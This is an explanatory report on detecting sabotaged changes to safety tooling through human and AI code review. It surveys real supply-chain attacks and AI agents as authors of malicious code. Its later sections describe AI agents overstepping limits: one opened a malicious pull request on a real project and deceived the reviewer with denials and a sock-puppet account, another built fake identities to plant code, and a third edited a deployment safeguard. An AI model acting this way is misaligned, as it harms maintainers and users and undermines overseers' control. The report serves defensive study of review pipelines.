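# Catching sabotaged changes to safety-critical software with human and AI code review

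## What has to be protected, and what code review is asked to do

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Programmers use review mainly to find mistakes and keep code readable, but it is also a defence against insiders who try to damage the software. This defence matters most for safety tooling, which is software meant to prevent, detect or measure harm by other systems, because its failure removes a protection. A sabotaged change is a proposed change that its author intends to weaken the software, by adding, altering or leaving out code.

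One piece of safety tooling is a monitor for AI systems, such as the one OpenAI runs over the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a language model reads each agent's session after it ends, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to a person. Another is an evaluation harness, which gives an AI model tasks and computes a score that the developer may use to decide whether the model is safe to release. The third example, a login library, is older and more ordinary software that many programs use to check passwords and decide whom to let in.

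All three can fail without anyone noticing, whereas customers would complain within the hour if a sabotaged change broke the search box on a shopping site. A monitor that no longer fires looks exactly like one with nothing to report, which is the correct output on most days. A weakened harness still prints a plausible score. A weakened login library still admits every legitimate user, so daily use doesn't reveal the flaw. When safety tooling is too strict, staff soon notice the false alarms and demand a fix, but tooling that has become too lax may stay that way for months. This makes it more important to catch a sabotaged change before it goes in.

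### From pull request to release

Suppose a developer proposes to tidy up the code that loads a monitor's list of dangerous actions, and the new version skips one category. The developer works in a copy of the repository, which holds the project's code and history. Each saved step is a commit, a set of edits with an author's name and a short message. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge these commits into the project, with a title, a description and a place for review. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds and removes. The metadata is the text around the diff, such as the description and the commit messages. The developer, who wants the change accepted, writes this metadata, and it shapes what a reviewer expects to find.

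Automated tests usually run first. They run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch the missing category only if a test gives the monitor an action of that kind. The author may also have edited the tests in the same pull request.

The AI reviewer comes next. It is a language model, usually with tools to read the repository, that comments on the change or recommends accepting or rejecting it. Those tools matter because the decisive evidence can be in code that the change didn't touch, as a study of AI security review points out (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Verdict to Diagnosis*). In this example, the diff shows a new loading function that looks complete, and the reviewer can tell that a category is missing only by checking the old list in another file.

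A human reviewer then reads the change, often with the AI reviewer's comments already attached. If the reviewers are satisfied, a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes into a project) merges the pull request, and its commits join the main line of code. In small projects the human reviewer and the maintainer are the same person. A machine then runs the build, which turns source code into files that computers can run and often pulls in other people's libraries. The release makes those files available to users and other systems. Reviewers read source code and seldom look at the built files, so they miss anything inserted between merge and release. The remedy is provenance, a verifiable record of which source code and build process produced a released file.

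The review pipeline is the whole sequence of automated and human steps from proposal to released software. Not every organisation puts the steps in this order. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, runs an AI reviewer over its own code. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, explains that the reviewer checks pull requests already merged into the main branch and alerts a security engineer when it classifies one as malicious. Because the alert comes after the merge, flawed code may run for a while before anyone removes it. For a monitor or a login library, a reviewer that can hold up the merge is clearly preferable.

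### Who might write a sabotaged change

Chen and colleagues assume that the author of a pull request controls its title, its description and everything it adds or modifies, including code, comments, documentation and tests. They apply this assumption to outside contributors, stolen accounts and AI agents, and they want reviewers to treat all of that material as untrusted. Reviewers need to verify a comment's claim that another function has already checked the input, and a passing test may rest on the same false assumption as the code. In their model, the author does not control the code as it stood before the pull request or the review machinery.

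An outsider fits this model well. Almost anyone can propose a change to an open-source project under a made-up name, but someone else has to accept it.

Someone using a stolen account starts with the owner's access rights and reputation. Lamb and colleagues describe an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used component for build pipelines, in which the attacker used a stolen access token, a string of characters that lets its holder act for an account. The token allowed the attacker to write to the repository, and the attacker made the commit look like the work of a familiar software-updating bot. Lamb and colleagues think even organisations with two-person review could easily miss a change like that. If a project lets such an account write to it directly, there may be no pull request to review.

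A trusted maintainer can approve changes as well as write them, and can often alter the review rules, edit the AI reviewer's instructions and publish releases. This puts the maintainer inside the boundary that Chen and colleagues take as given. Reviewing diffs more carefully does little to stop someone who can choose which ones are reviewed. An outsider can also become a maintainer. The person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in 2024, first spent years earning that position with useful work.

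An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running tools and editing files, with little or no step-by-step direction. It usually has roughly the same permissions as a junior colleague. For instance, GitHub's Copilot automations propose changes for developers to approve (Constantin, 2026, in *GitHub Universe*). But an agent can produce pull requests far faster, and an AI company may assign it to edit the monitor that watches it. The AI reviewer may also be a copy of the same model, which raises the risk of correlated misses, where different reviewers overlook the same flaws. When that happens, a second reviewer adds much less protection than an independent one would.

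### Sabotage and accident

A missing line in the monitor's loading function could be sabotage or a mistake, and the omission alone doesn't show which. The difference is intent. For an AI agent, intent doesn't have to imply an inner life. It means only that something in the model's training or instructions steered it toward the weakness, rather than the model introducing it by accident.

Published accounts differ on whether a reviewer should try to judge intent. Lamb and colleagues built a tool to do this, which takes the diff and clues such as the author's identity and the type of repository, then labels the change benign or malicious with a written explanation. Chen and colleagues hold that a reviewer cannot infer intent and should look for the flaw, regardless of who introduced it or why. Judging intent suits the attacks Lamb and colleagues describe, where the inserted code steals passwords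 or keys and has no innocent explanation. It is harder with safety tooling, because a change that only has to stop a monitor from firing need not steal anything or contact anyone, and can look like an honest mistake. For such changes, it is better to look for the flaw first and consider motive after finding it.

Most studies of detection measure accidental flaws, partly because confirmed sabotage is scarce. Lamb and colleagues found no ready-made collection of malicious pull requests and spent months assembling one from real attacks, simulated attacks and harmless changes. Accidental flaws also come with an answer key, since a later security patch shows where the flaw was and what the correct code looks like. Chen and colleagues rely on this. Their test collection holds 89 pull requests that they label malicious:

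- 33 come from project histories in which developers fixed a security hole incompletely and had to return to it later.
- 44 start from real security fixes behind advisories published in 2025. In seven of these the researchers withheld one protective piece of the fix, and in 37 they reversed a protection so that the diff shows its removal.
- 12 are previously unknown vulnerabilities that the researchers' own tool turned up in working projects.

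None of these routes requires that anyone meant harm. "Malicious" in this study describes the role a pull request plays in the test.

Detection rates from collections like this one probably overstate how well a reviewer would do against real sabotage of safety tooling. Accidental flaws occur wherever a programmer's attention lapsed, but a saboteur can choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss and write a description that makes the change seem routine. Some real attackers leave traces that no honest programmer would, such as the false author name in the tj-actions case. Such traces make detection easier, but it would be unwise to count on them.

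### How many changes there are

For a small login library, two experienced people reading every line may still be the best review available. A whole company or a large open-source project has too many changes to review this way. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software development, developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse*. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) reported a peak of 90 million and attributed the growth to work done by AI agents. By August the figure was about 130 million, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, and monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Chen and colleagues cite these August numbers as the reason automated tools increasingly determine which changes get human attention.

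Commits are a poor guide to reviewers' workload because an agent working in a loop may commit after nearly every action, according to a GitHub engineer quoted in Smith's *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (2026). Smith also gives GitHub's September total as 7.38 billion commits, which is so far above the August figure that the two were almost certainly counted differently. Pull requests are a better measure because each one requires a decision. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, and implies a total of somewhat under 275 million.

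GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* acknowledges that the volume of contributions has burdened several communities, and projects can now cap how many open pull requests some users may have. Datadog alone handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. At fifteen minutes each, a careful human reading would take 2,500 hours, or the full working week of more than sixty people. The AI reviewer that Chen and colleagues built took a median of 79 to 167 seconds per pull request, depending on the set-up. Safety tooling is normally a small part of an organisation's code, though, so an organisation that knows which part it is can have people read those changes closely and leave more of the rest to AI reviewers.

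### Recall, false positives and precision

Volume also affects how to read a reviewer's error rates. Recall is the share of flawed changes in which the reviewer finds the flaw. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless changes the reviewer blocks. Precision is the share of blocked changes that are flawed.

In a week with 10,000 pull requests, of which ten are sabotaged, a reviewer with 80% recall would find eight of the ten. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it would also block 999 of the 9,990 harmless changes, so precision would be 8 out of 1,007, or less than 1%. The security team would have to investigate more than a hundred blocked changes for each sabotaged one, and would soon stop looking carefully. With a false-positive rate of 0.03% and the same recall, the reviewer would block about three harmless changes, and precision would rise to 8 out of 11, or 73%.

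Both rates come from practice. Lamb and colleagues report that their early prototypes wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless changes and that six months of work brought this below 0.03%. The lower figure is the company's own and amounts to about one false alarm in 3,300 harmless changes. That is too rare to measure on a test set of a few hundred, so the figure presumably relies on the months when the tool ran on live code and security staff checked every alert. Chen and colleagues' tool wrongly blocked four or five of 50 harmless changes, depending on which language model it used. Those 50 were hard cases, each a complete fix in security-sensitive code, so the rate on everyday changes could well be lower.

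A reviewer can also block a flawed change but name the wrong problem. Chen and colleagues therefore separately count attributable blocks, which are rejections that name the actual flaw and support it with evidence from the code.

Recall is harder to measure on live code than the false-positive rate. Staff can check every alert, but nobody has a list of the sabotaged changes that raised no alert. To measure its own recall, an organisation has to place known flaws, called seeded flaws, in a test copy of the software and count how many the review finds.

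## Documented malicious changes and what caught them

For nine attempts to sabotage widely used software between 2003 and 2026, the public record is detailed enough to establish who wrote the change, whether anyone else reviewed it, what exposed it and how long that took. Only one of the targets, a security scanner called Trivy, is clearly safety tooling, though several others are closely tied to logins or secret keys.

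### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format in the 2000s with help from others, and in 2021 he was still maintaining XZ Utils, unpaid. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) had modified OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so that it loaded a system component that in turn loaded XZ's library. Whoever controlled the library could run code inside the login server. An organisation that reserved its closest review for safety tooling would probably not have included XZ, because compression programs are not usually classed as safety tooling.

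The attacker used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates the first contribution to 29 October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless settings file for text editors. Jia Tan then sent more patches (small proposed edits), which still look fine in hindsight. In April 2022 a correspondent called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone called Dennis Ens joined the complaints the following month.

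Collin apologised for being slow. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that XZ was an unpaid hobby. About two weeks later Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. The security journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities, created to push Collin into giving up control.

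By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without asking anyone, and in March 2023 they built their first release. Two days later they arranged to receive XZ's bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source projects. In June 2023 another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later used as its entry point. Collin, who was honest and experienced, reworked the last of Jansen's edits before Jia Tan merged it. He had almost no chance of seeing the danger, because the edit looked like an ordinary optimisation and the code that would exploit it was not yet in the repository.

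Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. The larger part went into the public repository on 23 February, disguised among the binary files that XZ uses as test inputs. The project already had many of these files, and a person can't read them as text. The other part was a script that unpacked the hidden code and built it into the library. Jia Tan put it only in the release archive, the packaged source code that distributions download and build from, and published that archive a day later as version 5.6.0. A reviewer who read every commit in the repository would not have seen the script. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed it, but release archives normally contain many generated files that the repository lacks, so one more did not look odd.

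A smaller change from the same week is arguably more relevant to safety tooling. XZ's command-line program could sandbox itself with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do. On 28 February Jia Tan introduced a tiny error into the code that checks whether a computer supports Landlock. The check then always failed, so the build left the sandbox out. The repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error, though Jia Tan may have forged the entry. The change only removed a protection, and users would have noticed no difference.

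Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), gives the time for a failed login as 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds after. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. He also found that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new "test" files.

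The Intercept (2024) described the discovery as inadvertent, and Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. Others had already seen some of the same symptoms. According to Cox, Valgrind errors began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a plausible but false fix, then released a revised backdoor in version 5.6.1. The explanation came from the project's maintainer, and nobody challenged it for nearly three more weeks.

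Freund alerted Debian and the other distributions privately on 28 March 2024, 34 days after the hidden code entered the repository and about 29 months after Jia Tan's first patch. Most distributions that had picked up the bad versions had put them only in pre-release editions. Jansen had reappeared three days before Freund's report to urge Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to do the same on the day of the report.

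### Event-stream and the hypocrite commits

Six years before the XZ attack, a volunteer gained control of a project in much the same way, with far less effort. Event-stream was a small JavaScript component with well over a million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and in 2018 he gave publishing rights to a stranger who offered to take over. The new maintainer added a second, little-known component, so anyone who installed event-stream also got it automatically. In October, a new version of that component contained hidden code targeting one Bitcoin wallet program. As with XZ, the malicious code was in the published package but not in the component's public source.

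No one else had to approve any of this. The hidden code used a function that the makers of Node.js, the system it ran on, had marked as outdated, so some developers began seeing a warning in unrelated tools. One of them traced the warning to the malicious code and reported it in November, more than six weeks after it was published.

The University of Minnesota's experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is the one case where reviewers read deliberately flawed changes before accepting them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent kernel maintainers a handful of patches under false names. Each of these "hypocrite commits," as they called them, appeared to fix a minor bug but would supply the missing condition for a more serious one. The researchers said they planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, so that nothing harmful would reach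 users.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated the following spring and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. The one patch a maintainer accepted appears to have contained no real flaw, because the researchers had misjudged how the surrounding code worked. This is a good result for the reviewers, but the sample is far too small to give a detection rate. The board also had volunteers re-examine 435 earlier commits from the university, nearly all made in good faith. They judged 349 correct, but 39 still needed repair and later work had already fixed another 25. The same review process had therefore let in dozens of honest mistakes.

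The ethics dispute was about consent. The university's ethics board had exempted the project because it judged that the project studied a process, not people. Kernel developers objected that maintainers are people, that many are volunteers, and that Wu and Lu had used their time on fake work without asking. Wu and Lu replied that reviewers behave differently when they expect a test. That is true, but security testers inside companies face the same problem, and they usually get permission from the organisation's leaders without telling the individual reviewers. Wu and Lu had not obtained such permission.

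The argument escalated in April 2021, when another student from the university submitted patches that maintainers found useless or wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected a second experiment. He stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed reverting its earlier ones. Within days the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The advisory board later asked the university to have experienced developers check its patches internally before sending them.

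### Break-ins to the repository

Other attackers never tried to persuade a reviewer. The Linux kernel's developers kept their main repository in a system called BitKeeper, and a separate server offered a copy of the source code for people who preferred an older tool. In November 2003 an intruder broke into that server and added two lines to the copy. The lines looked like a routine error check but would have let an ordinary program take full control of the machine.

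Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed the change within about a day. His software regularly exported changes from the main repository to the copy, and one file in the copy no longer matched. The added lines also lacked the link to an approval record that every genuine change carried. McVoy posted the lines to the developers' mailing list, where readers soon worked out what the code did. The lines never reached the main repository.

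PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, had a similar break-in on 28 March 2021. An attacker pushed a change to the project's own code server under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and described it as a typo fix. The change would have let an outsider run commands on any website that used the altered version. Other contributors routinely read new commits after they land, and they spotted and reversed this one within hours. The attacker then put the code back under the name of another developer, Nikita Popov, and the team removed it again. No release included it. Contributors reviewed the change only after it was in the repository, and they caught it in time only because the code was blatant and the next release was some way off.

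In July 2025, Amazon released malicious code before anyone caught it. The code was in the extension that adds Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, to the Visual Studio Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the build configuration had more permissions than it should have. An outsider used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included it in a release.

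A hacker added a written instruction to the Amazon Q Developer extension, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the hacker used an alias and wanted to draw attention to the product's weak security. *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* (Daily Security Review) dates the merge to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery, by outside security researchers, to 23 July. Amazon's own process did not stop the code. AWS found that it reached users' machines but failed to run because of a syntax error.

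### A compromised scanner and two attacks on LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner that searches software for known security holes, and many organisations run it automatically on every change. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, described an attack on it in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation and stole a privileged access token. The team found out and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also repointed existing version labels at malicious code, so users began running it without having changed anything themselves.

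The malicious code collected passwords and keys from the machines where Trivy ran. It then let the normal scan proceed, so users saw the output they expected. Going by the published account, the scanner could still find security holes. The attackers wanted its access to the build process, where a scanner can often reach stored credentials.

The Trivy team identified the attack after about three hours, although one affected component remained available for roughly twelve. The attackers still had access, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded certain Trivy versions between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March may have had their credentials leaked.

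One project that ran the compromised scanner was LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs send requests to many language models. Companies use it to control and log that traffic, and it often holds their keys to the AI services. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the March attack to three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it to a particular version, ran the scanner in the same environment as everything else, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there, which the compromised scanner exposed to the attackers.

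On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the evidence pointed to a direct upload that bypassed the project's official workflow. Dholakia and Jaff confirmed that no malicious code had entered the main branch, so reviewing LiteLLM's pull requests would not have revealed the attack.

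A bug revealed the malware by making it launch endless copies of itself until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* that it made the first report to PyPI. LiteLLM put the exposure time at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figures are more reliable because PyPI ran the service and imposed the quarantine. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that window.

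LiteLLM rebuilt its release process afterwards, but attackers got through the new one in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack back to 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file containing a master key to a public repository. The team removed the file quickly and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. The key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents wrote pull requests. The system submitted them with an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to steal the owner's token, then stole tokens belonging to two engineers.

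The attacker first tried to get a change merged into the repository that controls releases, but could not get approval because the project tightly restricted who could give it. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction and pushed the change directly. Publishing normally needed a further approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could now publish a release. The attacker met the two-person requirement alone by starting the release with one stolen token and approving it with another.

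LiteLLM later acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malicious version, so users who checked the signature would have found it genuine. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package went up at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. This was still too slow to prevent damage. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads and reports that the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

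### Where review stood in the path

Times in the table run from the arrival of the malicious code in a repository or release until someone recognised it.

| Case | Author | Did anyone else review it? | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | Unknown intruder on a secondary server | No | Automatic comparison with the main repository | About a day |
| Event-stream, 2018 | Volunteer who had taken over the project | No | Warning about an outdated function | Over six weeks |
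| Hypocrite commits, 2020 | University researchers under false names | Yes, before merging | Reviewers' objections; the researchers disclosed the experiment | Caught before merging |
| PHP, 2021 | Intruder using two developers' names | Only after it was in the repository | Routine reading of new commits | Hours |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Maintainer who had spent two years earning trust | Not the backdoor; probably the Landlock change | Slow logins and memory errors | 34 days |
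| Amazon Q, 2025 | Outsider with an over-powerful token | No effective review | Outside researchers | Ten days, six of them after release |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Intruders with stolen credentials | No | The project's own team | About three hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Intruders with stolen publishing credentials | No | Bug that crashed users' machines | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Intruder with the owner's token | Approval rule blocked the first attempt; the intruder then switched it off | Outside researcher | About 26 minutes after publication |

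In most of these cases, no independent reviewer saw the code in time, because the attackers had the right to merge or publish it, or had stolen that right. The Minnesota experiment is the clear exception, and its reviewers did well. LiteLLM's approval rule also blocked the change in October until the attacker removed the rule, but Jensen and Wang credit the restriction on who could approve, and they don't describe anyone recognising the change as an attack. The first job in setting up a review pipeline is therefore to find every way code can reach a release without review, since a better reviewer, human or AI, can't help there.

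The cases provide much less evidence about how well reviewers recognise sabotage when they do see it. Reviewers probably saw the Landlock error and failed to recognise it. They caught the PHP commit, but its code was crude.

Several of the discoveries came from luck and the attackers' poor work. Event-stream's attacker used an outdated function, the XZ backdoor slowed logins, and the March LiteLLM malware crashed its hosts. A syntax error prevented harm to Amazon's users. The 2003 comparison between two copies that should have matched had the best result of the deliberate checks and was also one of the simplest. After its March incident, LiteLLM made a similar comparison by hand between its earlier packages and their supposed source code. The same comparison would have flagged the two malicious versions.

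The short detection times in 2026 shouldn't reassure anyone who runs an internal monitor or evaluation harness, because software used inside one company doesn't get the outside scrutiny that a public package does. Thousands of people install a new LiteLLM release within minutes, and security companies watch the public package indexes for this kind of malware.

### What the list leaves out

All nine cases are known because something exposed them, so they are a poor sample of sabotage in general. Suppose attackers plant twenty noisy changes, which steal passwords from thousands of machines, and twenty quiet ones, which only weaken a check. If 90% of the noisy changes and 5% of the quiet ones are discovered, the public record will contain eighteen noisy cases and one quiet one. Those percentages are invented, but the real record is skewed in the same direction. Most of the attackers wanted to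 steal credentials or money or take over machines, and such attacks tend to leave traces. The Landlock change comes closest to quietly weakening a protection, and Collin fixed it only after Freund's warning had led people to re-examine Jia Tan's work.

The detection times are also skewed short. A backdoor planted in 2024 that takes six years to find cannot be in the table yet. The figures of hours and weeks describe attacks that people found fairly quickly, so the average for all sabotage must be longer, perhaps much longer.

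Sabotage inside companies is largely missing from these cases too. They all involve open-source code or publicly distributed packages, where outsiders could investigate and publish what they found. A company that catches an employee weakening its private software can often handle it without telling anyone.

Some omissions from the record make review look worse than it is. A maintainer who rejects a clumsy patch from a stranger has no reason to ask whether the stranger meant harm, so the attempt leaves no incident report. Reviewers may have stopped many sabotaged changes this way without knowing it. The number of attempts is known only for the Minnesota patches, because the people who made them disclosed it.

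## AI systems as authors of malicious changes

People seem to have made all nine of those attempts. In July 2026 an AI agent made another while taking a test of hacking skill run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything outside the test.

An AI agent can end up writing a sabotaged change in three ways. It may overreach, pursuing an assigned goal by means that nobody authorised. It may follow an instruction to sabotage, either from a researcher running an experiment or from an attacker who has gained control of it. Or it may sabotage unprompted, for its own ends. The resulting code could look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer limits on the task should reduce overreach, but an agent with its own ends might try to get around them.

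### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

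Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and neither involved proposing code to anyone. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The one-in-five figure is not a rate of sabotage, because most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and some were minor, such as appealing against an account suspension.

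AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block hacking. Neither company sells its model in this configuration. OpenAI (2026) adds in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the instructions listed the networks to attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the internet. In some runs AISI had also given the agent the wrong instructions, which led it to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

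In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent noticed that an open-source developer's email address used a domain name that also appeared in the test environment's records. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a target in the exercise. It opened a pull request containing malicious code on one of those projects.

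Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and warned the maintainer. The agent denied wrongdoing, edited the code and kept pressing for a merge. It then used a second account to vouch for the change, claiming to have reviewed it independently. Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request without merging it. Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion.

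Review did better here than in most of the earlier cases because someone recognised the sabotage before the merge. But it relied on one student who happened to look and didn't back down. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The agent's whole campaign took place between 25 and 28 July, while the XZ attacker, who also seems to have used fake supporters, built up the pressure over months. Friendly comments now take an attacker almost no effort, so a project should give them weight only when they come from people it already knows. The agent also claimed that its edit fixed an accidental mistake, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had swapped one malicious version for another. A reviewer who has objected to a change therefore needs to read the final version from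 scratch, including any part that the author says is now fixed.

AISI found out separately on 28 July, when general security monitoring alerted its security team to unusual data transfers from a test machine. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. Real-time monitoring of the agents' actions could have caught the pull request sooner, but AISI had none in place. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

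It is unclear whether the agent knew it was attacking real people. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews, but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office quotes the company's account of a separate, similar incident, in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The agent's belief makes no difference to the maintainer it attacks, but it matters for predicting what agents will do elsewhere, because an agent that attacks only what it believes is fake is safe only if it can tell real targets from fake ones.

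Anthropic and AISI both describe overreach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI says that the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge.

### Tests on simulated projects

AISI then built a test that recreates the situation safely. It places a model in a difficult simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the tools, the internet and the open-source projects, so the model being tested can't reach anything real.

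OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, states that Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra's actions included contributing malicious code to projects outside the exercise and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. It also made legitimate contributions to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted, as Jia Tan did with XZ.

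Stating the scope more clearly reduced the rate thirtyfold and took very little work, so anyone who assigns tasks to agents should do the same. But a written rule is not a good last safeguard, because Astra sometimes broke it. The test was designed to provoke this behaviour, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary programming.

AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke violations. In every one, Astra considered what was in scope in its written reasoning, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often tried to get the user's permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated. Asking for approval is therefore a weak safeguard when an agent runs unattended, and the system around the agent has to block the action if the user doesn't answer.

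Astra also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the setting is simulated, the 60 samples are much weaker evidence about real projects. However, in the Mythos 5 incidents, that model dismissed real surroundings as fake, which is a reason not to assume that Astra would attack only in simulations.

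XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

### Which kinds of sabotage researchers have seen

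Overreach is well documented, both on the real internet and in simulations. It also occurs in everyday engineering, in forms more relevant to safety tooling than the July pull request, where the agent was trying to gain access to a machine rather than weaken a protection.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, a user had asked for an emergency deployment straight from an unreviewed branch, which had not yet been merged into the main code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment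 script to make an exception. The user had asked for that outcome and nothing suggests a hidden motive, but the edit weakened a control meant to keep unreviewed code away from users. A reviewer looking only for malice might well approve it.

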